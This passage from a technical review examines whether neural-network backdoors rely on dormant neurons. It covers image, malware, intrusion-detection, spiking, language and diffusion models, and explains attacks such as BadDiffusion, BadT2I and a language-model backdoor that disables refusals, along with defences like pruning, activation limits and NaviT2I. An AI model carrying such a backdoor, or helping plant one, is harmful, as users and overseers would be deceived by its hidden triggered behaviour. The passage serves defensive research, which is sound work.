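A simpler experiment with DFST, the attack that uses a style filter, gives better evidence. Cheng and colleagues set every neuron's limit at 3.5 standard deviations above its clean average, a level that clean images should rarely exceed. Attack success fell from 99.8% to about 20%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90%. This attack therefore relied mostly on unusually high activations. To reduce attack success to 4% with the same rule, they had to lower the limits to 1.5 standard deviations, which reduced clean accuracy to 40%. Using a separate limit for each neuron gave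 the same attack success but reduced accuracy by less than one point.

These results do not show that the backdoors depend on few neurons, because the activation limits apply throughout the network. For the Reflection attack, there is evidence that the backdoor does not. When Cheng and colleagues used Reconstructive Neuron Pruning against this attack, attack success and clean accuracy fell together as they pruned more neurons. They conclude that some neurons serve both the backdoor and the clean task. A poor ranking of the neurons could produce the same curves, but the activation limits worked much better on this attack, as one would expect if the two tasks share neurons.

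The limits worked less well against Adap-Blend and against two recent attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT, that leave the labels of the poisoned training examples correct. Cheng and colleagues suggest that NARCISSUS and COMBAT make only extremely subtle changes to activations.

Cheng and colleagues also trained BadNets networks to keep clean and poisoned activations close together. At the strongest setting, their measure of the squared difference fell from 0.1108 to 0.0015, yet the attack still succeeded every time when no defence was applied. A working backdoor can therefore produce very small changes in activation. Limiting the activations still reduced attack success to about 1%. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to poisoned activations remaining slightly higher than clean ones. The network may also have rescaled its activations, which would reduce the measured difference without weakening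 the backdoor.

In another variant, the trigger worked on about 98% of pictures from one class and about 3% of the others. A neuron that detects the trigger can't determine the output alone in such a network, because the backdoor also depends on the features of that class. The activation limits brought attack success below 4.4%, so this backdoor also seems to depend on high activations somewhere in the network.

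### Malware classifiers

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, found a similar shift in networks that classify programs as harmful or harmless. The backdoor makes such a network label malware as harmless if it contains the trigger. They trained a small network of four fully connected layers on Windows programs, each described by 2,351 numbers, and measured how much every neuron contributes to the backdoor:

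ζ = L(F) − L(F without the neuron)

L is the network's error on malware with the trigger, measured against the correct label. A large ζ means the network recognises this malware better after the neuron is pruned. Nguyen and colleagues took the 20% of neurons with the highest ζ in each layer and recorded their activations on malware with and without the trigger. The trigger shifted the activations in the backdoored network, and the shift grew from layer to layer. A network trained on clean data showed no substantial shift.

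The result extends the pattern beyond images and convolutional layers, but it concerns a shift in activation rather than dormancy. A fifth of every layer is also not a small set, and Nguyen and colleagues chose that share in advance. They acknowledge that ζ does not measure the joint effect of several neurons, so it can miss redundant ones.

The comparison with the clean network is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues selected neurons in the backdoored network and then recorded the same neurons in the clean one, where they may have entirely different functions. The trigger also consists of features that make a program look harmless to any classifier trained on these data, and the clean network mislabelled almost 90% of the malware that carried it. The trigger must therefore have changed some of the clean network's activations, probably in neurons that the plot doesn't show.

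To remove the backdoor, Nguyen and colleagues train a second network to imitate the backdoored network's batch-normalisation statistics, and treat the neurons with the largest gradients as suspected backdoor neurons. They then add noise to the original network's weights and fine-tune it, reversing the updates to the suspected neurons on every other pass. On the Windows programs, attack success fell from about 99% to 15–18%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it above 99%. On Android apps, where the attack protected a single malware family, it fell from 83–100% to 1–13%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points.

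In the Windows result, the repaired network resists the trigger far better than a clean network does, so the repair did more than remove the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues report that the repaired network also mislabels more harmless programs as malware. Because the repair changes weights throughout the network, its success doesn't show that the suspect neurons carried the backdoor.

### Clean and poisoned inputs can activate the same neurons

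Liu and colleagues first linked pruning to dormant neurons in face, speech and traffic-sign networks. In a second experiment, they produced networks for the same three tasks in which the pattern fails because clean and poisoned inputs activate the same neurons. In the last convolutional layer of the face network, about 84% of the neurons were dormant on both kinds of input, and the rest handled both clean faces and faces with the sunglasses. In the same layer of the other two networks, only about 3% of the neurons were active for traffic signs and 15% for speech.

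The backdoors still worked, with attack success of 99.8% for faces and 78% for speech, about the same as in the ordinary backdoored networks. For traffic signs it was 90%, compared with 99%. Clean accuracy was within 3 points of the ordinary networks' for traffic signs and within half a point for faces and speech.

Pruning the neurons that are quiet on clean inputs no longer helped. In the face network, clean accuracy fell first and was already below 23% by the time attack success dropped. In the speech network, both fell gradually together, and reducing attack success to 13% meant a 55% drop in clean accuracy, compared with 4% in the ordinary network. In the traffic-sign network, attack success stayed high even as clean accuracy fell.

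Neurons that carry a backdoor therefore need not be dormant on clean inputs, even for the same task and trigger. The backdoor may still be concentrated in few neurons, in a sense, because all signals through the face network's last convolutional layer, including the backdoor's, pass through about 16% of its neurons. The clean task relies on those neurons too, so knowing that they are few is of little help to a defender.

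Fine-tuning should also change neurons more easily if clean inputs activate them, because those neurons receive a gradient. The traffic-sign results fit this: after fine-tuning alone, attack success was 42% in the shared-neuron network and 92% in the ordinary one. In the speech networks, however, it was 52% with shared neurons and 43.5% without. Fine-tuning removed both face backdoors completely.

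### Suppression and graded strength

Liu and colleagues suggested, but did not measure, that a trigger could also work by suppressing active neurons or by activating shared neurons unusually strongly. Simple arithmetic shows how either could work in a ReLU network.

For graded strength, suppose a neuron detects red areas. Its activation a is at most 5 on clean traffic signs, and the trigger raises it to 12. A neuron in the next layer can compute

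d = φ(a − 6)

which is 0 on every clean sign and 6 on a sign with the trigger. Pruning the red detector would remove the backdoor, but the network would also lose its ability to see red. Limiting a to 5 would make d zero on every sign without changing anything on clean ones. This is the kind of neuron for which activation limits have an advantage over pruning, and the DFST result suggests that real backdoors use it.

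For suppression, suppose a neuron that detects the outline of a sign has an activation b of at least 6 on every clean sign. The trigger acts on it through negative weights and reduces b to 0. The next layer can compute

d = φ(3 − b)

which is 0 on clean signs and 3 with the trigger. An upper limit on b can't remove this backdoor, because the trigger lowers b instead of raising it, and pruning b would leave the backdoor permanently active.

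In both examples, d itself is dormant on clean signs and active on poisoned ones. A layer in which clean and poisoned inputs share neurons can therefore feed a later layer that contains a classic backdoored neuron. Liu and colleagues plot activations only for the last convolutional layer, so their result doesn't rule out such neurons in the fully connected layers that follow.

But a network doesn't need a neuron like d. It outputs the class with the highest score, and this comparison can act as the threshold, so no neuron has to be dormant on clean inputs.

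### Intrusion detection

The pattern also failed in a network whose training was not designed to avoid it. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and colleagues trained networks to recognise attacks in internet traffic records. Each network had five fully connected layers of 512 ReLU neurons. The trigger was a slight variation in a packet-header value that normally stays constant within a connection, and it made the network treat an attack as normal traffic. On the two data sets, the backdoor worked on 99.8% and 100% of poisoned inputs, and accuracy on clean inputs was 98.9% and 99.8%.

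Bachl and colleagues then pruned the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean data, first in all layers and then in only the first or only the last. None of these versions removed the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell if they pruned too much. They tried three explanations:

- The average might hide neurons that respond rarely but strongly, so they ranked neurons by how often they are active instead.
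- Dropout, a technique that randomly switches neurons off during training, might have spread the backdoor over many neurons.
- The data contain far fewer attacks than normal connections, so they reversed the backdoor to make normal traffic look like an attack.

The backdoor survived in every case. Bachl and colleagues then computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. The neurons that pruning removed first did not have the highest correlations, as they should have if pruning worked as intended. Many correlations lay between 0 and 1, and the researchers conclude that most neurons serve both the backdoor and ordinary traffic.

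A partial correlation is weak evidence for this, because even a neuron that responds only to the trigger can correlate partially with it. Suppose half the inputs are poisoned, and the neuron outputs 0 on all clean inputs, 2 on half of the poisoned ones and 10 on the rest. Its correlation with the trigger is only about 0.73. The failure of pruning is stronger evidence, and it shows that the quietest neurons did not carry the backdoor alone.

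The trigger may explain the difference from the image classifiers. The header value varied in only 7 of more than 2 million connections in one data set and 965 of more than 2.3 million in the other, so it is almost an unused input, like the third coordinate in Manoj and Blum's linear example. Clean data barely constrain the weights on that input, so training can attach the trigger to any of the 512 neurons in the first layer, including those that ordinary traffic already uses. The spare capacity would then lie in unused weights rather than unused neurons. Bachl and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that only pruning the first layer noticeably weakened the backdoor after one pass of fine-tuning, mainly on one data set. They attribute the first layer's importance to the simplicity of the trigger.

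Fine-tuning alone was no better. It lowered the backdoor's success only slightly and took longer than training a new network from scratch.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, behaved more like the image classifiers. In a decision tree, each input ends at one leaf that determines the answer. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves answering "normal" that clean data used least, starting with the shallowest in ties. On one data set, the backdoor's success approached zero, and accuracy was still above 99% with 90% of the leaves removed. On the other, about 30% of the backdoor's success remained. They attribute this to normal connections in which the header value also varies, which use some of the same leaves as the backdoor.

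### Spiking networks

Pruning also did little against a backdoor in spiking networks. *Temporal Poisoning* reports pruning results for a convolutional network and a transformer on each of three data sets, with three training runs for each combination. Removing the quietest neurons lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. Attack success did not change in three of the six cases and fell by 12, 25 and 28 percentage points in the other three, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points. The average drops may therefore reflect differences between training runs more than any effect of pruning.

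This is a clean-label attack, meaning that the attacker alters only training examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. The paper's explanation is that the network would then have to learn the trigger with the neurons it already uses for clean inputs. The paper doesn't test this, for example by comparing the neurons' firing rates on clean and poisoned inputs.

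Results from image classifiers suggest that clean labels alone do not explain the difference. Two of the attacks that Cheng and colleagues tested, SIG and CL, also leave the labels correct. Fine-pruning reduced their success rates to 1.0% and 3.7%, while fine-tuning alone left them at 63.9% and 58.7%. Pruning apparently caused much of the reduction, so a clean-label backdoor can depend on neurons that are quiet on clean images. Something else about the spiking networks or the trigger, which changes only the timing of events, may explain the difference.

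### Language models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning a language model harms a backdoor more than general ability, measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One type of backdoor stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads cut its average success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%, while MMLU scores stayed at about 75% of their original level. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor occupies a smaller part of the network than general ability does. The difference is smaller after accounting for guessing, which gives an MMLU score of about 0.25. The drop in MMLU from 0.58 to 0.44 is then a loss of about 42% of the score above chance, compared with a loss of 52% to 67% of the backdoor's success. A second type of backdoor makes the model's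 tone negative. The same pruning cut its success from 46% to about 26%, a loss of 43%, so it was no more fragile than general ability. After 90% pruning, MMLU scores were at chance level, but this backdoor's success had risen to between 61% and 81%. The experiment removes whole heads and layers and compares no activations, so it tests only whether a backdoor depends on a small part of the network.

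### The studies and the three claims

The table combines these results with the main earlier ones.

| Study and networks | Dormant on clean inputs | Highly active on poisoned inputs | Backdoor depends on few neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, traffic signs | Yes, on average | Yes | Not tested, since they strengthened the neurons but didn't remove them |
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary backdoored networks | Yes for faces and speech | Yes for faces and speech | Partly, since pruning also removed many idle neurons |
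| Liu and colleagues, shared-neuron networks | No | Active, but on the same neurons as clean inputs | Few neurons are active at all, and the clean task needs them |
| Wang and colleagues, six image classifiers | Doubtful, with clean activation at 9% to 25% of the triggered level | Yes | Mixed, since 1% of a layer was enough for the attack, but stopping it took about 30% in one network |
| Wu and Wang, small digit classifier | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, two neurons |
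| Cheng and colleagues, eleven attacks on an image classifier | Not tested | Yes, for neurons chosen by importance | Not tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues, malware classifier | Not tested | Shifted, for neurons chosen by pruning | Not tested for a small group |
| Bachl and colleagues, intrusion detection | Evidence against, since pruning quiet neurons failed | Partial correlation with the trigger in many neurons | Not tested directly |
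| *Temporal Poisoning*, spiking networks | Evidence against, since pruning quiet neurons mostly failed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hughes and colleagues, language models | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed, and only for whole heads and layers |

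## Activation norms in backdoored diffusion models

Researchers have looked for dormant backdoored neurons almost exclusively in classifiers. A backdoored classifier gives the wrong label when its input contains the trigger. A backdoored diffusion model instead generates an image the attacker chose, or an image that follows the user's request except for an added element the attacker chose.

### Triggers and targets

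An unconditional diffusion model receives only noise as input, so the attacker has to put the trigger in that noise. Chou (2023) presents such an attack, BadDiffusion, in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models*. The attacker can plant the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model that has already been trained, which takes little compute. The backdoored model still generates ordinary images from ordinary noise, but it produces the attacker's target when a trigger, such as a grey square, is added to the noise.

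BadDiffusion does this by changing how training mixes images and noise. For a target picture y and a trigger r, the poisoned training input at noise level t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The input is noise plus the trigger at the highest noise level, where ᾱ_t is almost zero, and almost exactly the target picture at the lowest. The network has to predict the noise plus a share of the trigger, so each denoising step removes a little of both.

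In a text-to-image model, the trigger is usually an unusual character, word or phrase in the prompt. The target can be a fixed image, a patch in part of the picture, a different object or a different style. Lin and colleagues sort diffusion backdoors into three types of attack and five types of target, and say that classifier backdoors have only one type.

Text-to-image attacks also differ in which weights they change. BadT2I retrains the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise. EvilEdit rewrites weight matrices in the U-Net's cross-attention layers, and RickRolling changes only the text encoder. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion v1.5, taken from a copy of the benchmark's model card hosted by AlphaNeural. GPT-4o judged the pictures. The last column gives the share of poisoned prompts whose pictures kept the rest of the requested content.

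| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Weights changed | Attack success | Other content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, pixel version | Adds a patch | U-Net | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| BadT2I, style version | Changes the style | U-Net | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| BadT2I, object version | Swaps an object | U-Net | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| EvilEdit | Swaps an object | Cross-attention layers | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| RickRolling, target-prompt version | Replaces the whole prompt | Text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% |

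### Why results from classifiers may not carry over

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting and removing diffusion backdoors, notes that many classifier defences rely on decision boundaries, feature shifts or activation patterns, and considers these assumptions hard to transfer to diffusion models. Activation patterns in particular are likely to cause difficulties, for several reasons.

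A trigger can alter the image at every denoising step in a diffusion model, whereas a classifier processes each image only once. If the trigger shifts the image by 0.5% of the distance to the target at each of 50 steps, and the shifts add up, the image ends up 25% of the way to the target, although no neuron had to respond strongly at any step. Alternatively, the trigger could act only during the first few steps, and ordinary denoising could then complete the image it started.

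Diffusion models also have much larger outputs than classifiers. To change a classifier's answer, a backdoor only has to raise one score above the others, and a single strong neuron can do that. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a diffusion model outputs 3,072 numbers at every step, one for each colour value of each pixel. If the backdoor's target is a fixed photograph, the weights must store that photograph. A few neurons might still detect the trigger, but it would be surprising if they could also produce the target on their own.

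Clean and triggered runs differ less when the backdoor's target is only part of the image. When the pixel version of BadT2I adds a patch, the model usually still draws the rest of the image from the prompt, so most neurons should activate similarly with and without the trigger. A neuron that helps draw the patch may also help draw similar shapes in clean images, so it wouldn't be dormant on clean inputs.

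### The BackdoorDM experiment

Lin and colleagues looked for backdoored neurons with one of the visualisation tools in BackdoorDM, their benchmark of nine attacks and four defences. The tool records a neuron's output at each denoising step, once with clean inputs and once with poisoned ones, and compares the two norms. With F(x) for the neuron's output on input x, the comparison at step t is

difference = ‖F(x_poisoned)‖ − ‖F(x_clean)‖

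A positive value means the neuron is more active on the poisoned input. The set-up, which was applied to one model of each kind, was adapted from ConceptPrune, a method for finding neurons tied to ordinary concepts.

| | Unconditional model | Text-to-image model |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Denoising diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| Place of the trigger | Starting noise | Prompt |
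| Layers measured | First three convolutional layers | First two feed-forward layers |
| Neurons per layer | 128 | 1,280 |
| Denoising steps | 1,000 | 50 |

The main plot for the unconditional model uses BadDiffusion. At the start of generation, some neurons are much more active on noise with the trigger than on clean noise, while others are about equally active on both. The gap fades as the model removes the noise.

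In the text-to-image model, by contrast, the neurons react similarly to the trigger, so no small group stands out at first. Clearer differences between clean and poisoned prompts appear only in later steps.

Lin and colleagues say that the differences in activation "may indicate" backdoored neurons in diffusion models, and their caution is justified. The unconditional result supports the high-activation claim for a few layers, but a difference of norms, like TAC, can't show whether a neuron is dormant on clean inputs. They also don't report pruning the neurons that stand out, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor depends on them.

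Dormancy would be surprising in these layers. The first convolutional layer computes weighted sums of the noisy image, with no activation function before the output. Random noise makes nearly all of these sums non-zero, so every filter with non-zero weights outputs many positive and negative values, with or without a trigger. A neuron could be dormant deeper in the network, where it might respond only to a combination of features that noise alone never produces.

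### A trigger in the noise would affect the first layers of any network

The gap in the unconditional model may have a simpler explanation that the published experiment doesn't rule out. The first layers process the input directly, so adding a grey square to the noise will make filters that respond to grey areas more active, with or without a backdoor.

A made-up filter shows how large this effect could be. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels, so the filter produces a map with 1,024 positions. Suppose its bias is zero and its weights are scaled so that, on pure noise, each value in the map has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared values then add up to about 1,024, and the L2 norm is about 32. Now add a square trigger that raises the filter's output by 2 at 196 positions. Each of these adds 4 to the expected sum of squares, so the norm becomes

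√(1,024 + 196 · 4) ≈ 42.5

The norm has risen by a third. A second filter, whose weights cancel out on flat areas, would respond only at the edges of the square, so its norm would change much less. Some neurons would therefore be much more active on poisoned noise, while others would hardly react. Lin and colleagues found this pattern at the start of generation. The example would work the same way in a network without a backdoor.

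The gap could fade for an equally ordinary reason. In the poisoned training inputs, the trigger is multiplied by 1 − √ᾱ_t, which shrinks as the noise level falls. The table lists this multiplier for the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues used and shows its effect on the made-up filter. It assumes that generation follows the same path as training and that the rest of the input keeps the clean norm at 32.

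| Denoising steps completed | Share of the trigger still in the input | Norm with the trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 42.4 | 10.4 |
| 250 | 94% | 41.5 | 9.5 |
| 500 | 72% | 37.8 | 5.8 |
| 750 | 28% | 32.9 | 0.9 |
| 900 | 5% | 32.0 | Almost 0 |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because a real filter also responds to the image as it forms, but they could help separate the two explanations. If the measured gap follows this curve, with more than half of it left at the midpoint, the first layers may simply be responding to how much of the trigger remains. If the gap disappears within the first hundred steps, when almost all of the trigger should still be present, something else must be reducing it. One possibility is that some neurons detect the trigger early and then stop responding.

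The two explanations can also both be true. BadDiffusion trains the network to subtract the trigger along with the noise, so information about the trigger's shape has to pass from the input through the first layers to the output. Switching off the neurons that carry this information might well disrupt the backdoor. But those neurons would be ordinary detectors of edges and grey areas that the backdoor also uses, so pruning them would probably damage clean pictures too.

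A comparison with a clean network would help to settle this, and BadDiffusion makes that comparison easier than for most classifiers. If the attacker fine-tunes a clean model, each channel most likely detects the same feature before and after the attack, so an experimenter can compare the two versions channel by channel. This is unreliable for networks trained separately. If both versions showed equal gaps at the first step, given the same noise and the same trigger, the backdoor would have contributed nothing to the response. Lin and colleagues report no such control.

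Comparing the models at later steps takes more care. The clean model never learned to subtract the trigger, so it might turn the grey square into part of the picture. Its gap might then last longer than the backdoored model's. To compare how the two models respond at a late step, the experimenter should give both the same intermediate picture, taken from one of the two runs.

### Late differences in the text-to-image model

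In Stable Diffusion, the trigger is in the prompt, and the starting noise can be identical in the clean and poisoned runs. The prompt affects the U-Net only through its cross-attention layers. The first feed-forward layer comes after one of these and the second after two, so at the first denoising step the trigger has had little opportunity to change their inputs. One would therefore expect only a small difference in their activation norms at that step, even if the backdoor strongly affected deeper layers.

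Each generation step changes the picture slightly, so after a few dozen steps the pictures in the clean and poisoned runs are different. The first feed-forward layers then receive different inputs, even if they do nothing to recognise the trigger. For example, if the trigger turns a dog into a cat, neurons that respond to pointed ears may be more active near the end of the run, as they would be in a clean model asked for a cat.

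Comparing a poisoned prompt with an ordinary request for the same result would separate these cases. In the dog example, the experimenter would record the activations for "dog" with the trigger, "dog" without it, and "cat" without it. Neurons that respond equally to the triggered "dog" prompt and the "cat" prompt are probably drawing a cat. Neurons that respond only to the triggered prompt are better candidates for backdoored neurons, though they might instead be reacting to an unfamiliar character in the prompt. Putting the same trigger into a clean model's prompt would test for that.

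RickRolling offers another baseline because it leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged. Its altered text encoder turns the poisoned prompt into vectors that represent the attacker's prompt, and the U-Net generates the image they describe. Any difference in the U-Net's activations is therefore an unmodified network's normal response to a different prompt. If BadT2I, which does retrain the U-Net, produced late differences of the same size and shape as RickRolling's, they would not be evidence of backdoored neurons. EvilEdit changes the U-Net's cross-attention layers but not its feed-forward weights, so a feed-forward neuron that responds under this attack is an existing neuron receiving a new input.

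An attack that often fails also lowers the average change measured in a neuron's norm. The object version of BadT2I succeeded on only about 40% of poisoned prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.5. If a neuron's norm rises by 10 when the backdoor works and not at all otherwise, the average rise over all poisoned prompts is 4. Recording successful and failed prompts separately would avoid this and show whether a neuron's response predicts that the attack will work. Neurons that respond equally in both cases may detect the trigger but have little influence on the picture.

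The absence of a distinct group of neurons is equally hard to interpret. Near its input, the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.5 works on a 64 by 64 grid, so the norm of a feed-forward neuron there combines 4,096 values. If a neuron has the value 1 everywhere and the trigger raises it to 10 at four positions, its L2 norm rises only from 64 to about 67, and the neuron would not stand out in the plot. Triggers that change only a small part of the picture could easily produce such responses.

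The late timing may also be specific to these two layers and this measure. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) reports that trigger words change activations in the early steps.

### Hidden units or layer outputs

The text-to-image experiment most likely measured the hidden values of the feed-forward layer (the entries of h), though this isn't entirely clear. The formula in BackdoorDM refers to the neuron's output, which could also mean one of the layer's final outputs (an entry of W₂h). But Lin and colleagues give 1,280 neurons per layer, which matches the size of h in the first blocks of Stable Diffusion v1.5. In those blocks, h has 1,280 values for each position of the image, while the layer's final output has 320.

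The method they borrowed also fits this reading, because Chavhan and colleagues use the L2 norm of the values that enter a linear layer, and the values that enter W₂ are the entries of h. Their code, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, records neuron activations from the U-Net's feed-forward modules.

Whether the experiment measured the hidden values h or the layer's outputs affects how to interpret the finding that neurons react much alike. Each of the 320 outputs is a weighted sum of all 1,280 hidden values. If the trigger raised a single hidden neuron from 0 to 10, and that neuron had an outgoing weight of 0.1 to every output, all 320 outputs would rise by 1. A plot of the outputs would show a uniform shift, while a plot of the hidden values would show that only one neuron had changed. The experiment probably measured h, in which case the uniform result is more informative, because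 mixing by the output weights W₂ can't explain it.

The norm of a hidden value does not show how much that value affects the rest of the network. ConceptPrune therefore multiplies each norm by the size of the outgoing weight. BackdoorDM's difference omits the weight, so it measures activity rather than importance.

### How much of the network the plots cover

The measured layers are a small part of both networks. The first three convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 model contain about 300,000 weights, less than 1% of its 35.7 million. Each position in the third layer draws mainly on a 7 by 7 patch of the noisy image, which is too small to contain a large trigger. The first two feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion contain about 2.5 million of the U-Net's 860 million weights. The experiment didn't measure the U-Net's other 14 feed-forward layers.

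Most of the evidence from classifiers came from layers near the output. Gu and colleagues suspected that their traffic-sign network built its trigger detector over several layers. If diffusion models do the same, the first two or three layers are a poor place to look for it. But the group's digit classifiers seemed to have trigger detectors in the first layer, so such neurons can occur early when the trigger is simple and always in the same place, as a fixed square in the starting noise is.

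*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) studied how models generate ordinary concepts such as nudity, an artistic style or a church, and measured neuron activations in 22 layers of the U-Net, after the activation function. Some neurons were inactive in a model from which a concept had been erased, and became active again when an adversarial prompt brought the concept back. This suggests that particular inputs can reactivate quiet neurons in a text-to-image model, although these neurons have no connection to a planted backdoor. Across 185 pairs of original and adversarial prompts, the concept neurons had higher sensitivity scores than other neurons at each denoising step the study examined.

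For backdoors whose target is one fixed image, research on memorisation may be a better guide to where the responsible neurons are. A model that has memorised a training photograph reproduces it when given the right prompt, much as a backdoored model reproduces its target when triggered. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) looks for the neurons responsible for memorisation in a linear layer inside the feed-forward layers, scoring them by weights and activations. In both cases the weights have to store a particular picture, although memorisation happens by accident and a backdoor's trigger and target are chosen by an attacker.

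BackdoorDM's plots also lack summary statistics. For a single attack, the unconditional experiment produces 384,000 values (3 layers, 128 neurons and 1,000 steps) and the text-to-image experiment 128,000. With so many values, a few will look unusual by chance. If the differences of 384 neurons varied randomly around zero at a given step, the largest would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. Repeating the measurement with new noise would show whether the same neurons stand out each time. Counting the neurons above a threshold fixed in advance would make attacks easier to compare than they are by eye.

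These checks would not require building new backdoored models. According to the model card on AlphaNeural, the benchmark's evaluation, defence and visualisation tools can load the published files directly. An experimenter could run the same visualisation on a clean copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the same prompts, extend it to all 16 feed-forward layers, and check whether the neurons that stand out under BadT2I also stand out in the clean U-Net.

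## When during image generation the trigger changes activations

In the text-to-image part of the BackdoorDM experiment, clean and poisoned prompts produced clearly different activations only late in generation. But when Zhai's team masked single words in prompts, they found that the trigger changed activations most in the early denoising steps. They used this finding to build NaviT2I, a filter that checks each prompt before the model generates the full image. Anyone running the filter needs the model's weights and some clean prompts, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

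### Neuron coverage in four backdoored models

The team began with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neuron outputs that exceed a chosen threshold. This is a rough measure from software testing. They tested models backdoored with RickRolling, BadT2I, EvilEdit and VillanDiffusion, an attack that replaces the whole image. At every denoising step, they measured how much coverage changed when they masked one word, and averaged the change over 500 samples. They masked either the trigger or an ordinary word in poisoned prompts, and one word in clean prompts.

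Masking the trigger changed coverage much more than masking a word in a clean prompt, especially in the early steps. The gap was larger for RickRolling and VillanDiffusion than for BadT2I and EvilEdit. In the first two, masking an ordinary word in a poisoned prompt had almost no effect, which suggests that the trigger had already determined the picture. Masking ordinary words still had an effect in BadT2I and EvilEdit, which change only part of the picture.

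Coverage can miss large changes because it only counts how many outputs exceed the threshold, without tracking which ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs exceed it, and the trigger silences 50 of them while activating 50 others. Coverage stays at 20%, although 100 outputs have changed. The team considered the measure too coarse for detecting individual poisoned prompts and replaced it with a finer one.

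### Checking a prompt at the first denoising step

NaviT2I works as follows:

1. Make one copy of the prompt for each word, and replace that word with blank padding. Skip very common words such as "the", which would make poor triggers.
2. Run only the first denoising step on the original prompt and on each copy, always with the same starting noise.
3. Measure how much the activations differ between the original and each copy.
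4. Divide this by the distance between the text encoder's vectors for the two prompts.
5. Flag the prompt if one word has a far larger result than the others.

For a linear layer with n outputs, the difference in step 3 is

δ = (|a₁ − a′₁| + … + |aₙ − a′ₙ|) / n

where a is an output for the original prompt and a′ the same output for the copy. In a convolutional layer, the method first averages each channel over all positions and then applies the formula to the averages. It adds up the results from the different layers. The division in step 4 allows for the fact that masking an important word, such as "dog", changes the prompt's meaning and should change activations in any model.

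The prompt's score is its largest result divided by the average of its ordinary results, those below the 75th percentile. For example, if six words have results of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0, the first four are ordinary and average 1.0, so the score is 6. Without the last word, the score would be about 1.2. The method flags prompts that score more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, it will wrongly flag about 12% of clean prompts.

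The table gives results for Stable Diffusion v1.4. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the best AUROC among three earlier detectors.

| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy | Best earlier AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling, replaces the prompt | 99.9% | 91.2% | 95.4% |
| RickRolling, changes the style | 99.8% | 91.8% | 80.2% |
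| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | 98.9% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Personalised backdoor, swaps an object | 99.8% | 95.6% | 68.5% |
| BadT2I, invisible character as trigger | 97.0% | 91.4% | 62.1% |
| BadT2I, sentence as trigger | 89.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| EvilEdit, swaps an object | 85.5% | 71.7% | 57.8% |

The sentence trigger "I like this photo." may be harder to detect because its effect is spread over several words, and the filter masks only one word at a time. For EvilEdit and the personalised backdoor, the team kept only poisoned prompts on which the attack had worked, so the scores don't show how the filter handles failed attacks.

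For a prompt with K tested words, the filter runs the U-Net K + 1 times. Prompts in the test set had about six such words, so the filter needed about seven passes. Generating an image usually takes 50 or 100 passes, so the filter adds 14% or 7% to the computation. The filter took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 seconds for T2IShield, an earlier detector that runs all 50 steps.

### A limit on the prompt's influence in late steps

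Zhai's team also proved a theorem about how much the prompt can influence each step. Take two prompts, c and c′, and give the network the same partly denoised image x_t with each of them. The difference between its two noise predictions obeys

‖ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, c′)‖₂ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1/(2σ_t²)))

Here σ_t² is the variance of the noise still in the image, and the O notation omits a constant factor. The exponential is 0.88 when σ_t is 2, 0.14 when it is 0.5, and about 0.000004 when it is 0.2. So the prompt loses almost all its influence on the prediction as the noise disappears.

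The prompt strongly affects the network's best guess when the input is almost pure noise, because that input could have come from any picture. When little noise is left, the picture is clearly recognisable, and the network can find the noise without using the prompt.

The theorem assumes that the network predicts noise as well as possible for a distribution made up of distinct pictures. It also assumes that the probability of a given prompt going with a given picture is never exactly 0 or 1, and α measures how far these probabilities stay from those two values.

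A perfectly reliable backdoor would violate the second assumption. If a patch appears only in pictures whose prompts contain the trigger, the patch proves that the trigger was present, so α is zero and the bound is infinite. For a nearly perfect backdoor with α = 0.001, the bound is a thousand times looser than with α = 1. It still falls to about 0.004 when σ_t is 0.2, so the prompt's influence must still vanish, but later in generation.

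The bound also doesn't show that the trigger has a large effect early on, because it only sets a maximum, and a prompt's effect could stay far below that at every step. The bound covers only the network's output, not its internal activations, which could differ even when the outputs are the same.

More direct evidence comes from switching prompts partway through a 50-step generation. In the examples with BadT2I and RickRolling, the final image followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps. The backdoor worked when the trigger was present only at the start and failed when the trigger was introduced later.

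### Sensitivity to a word is not dormancy

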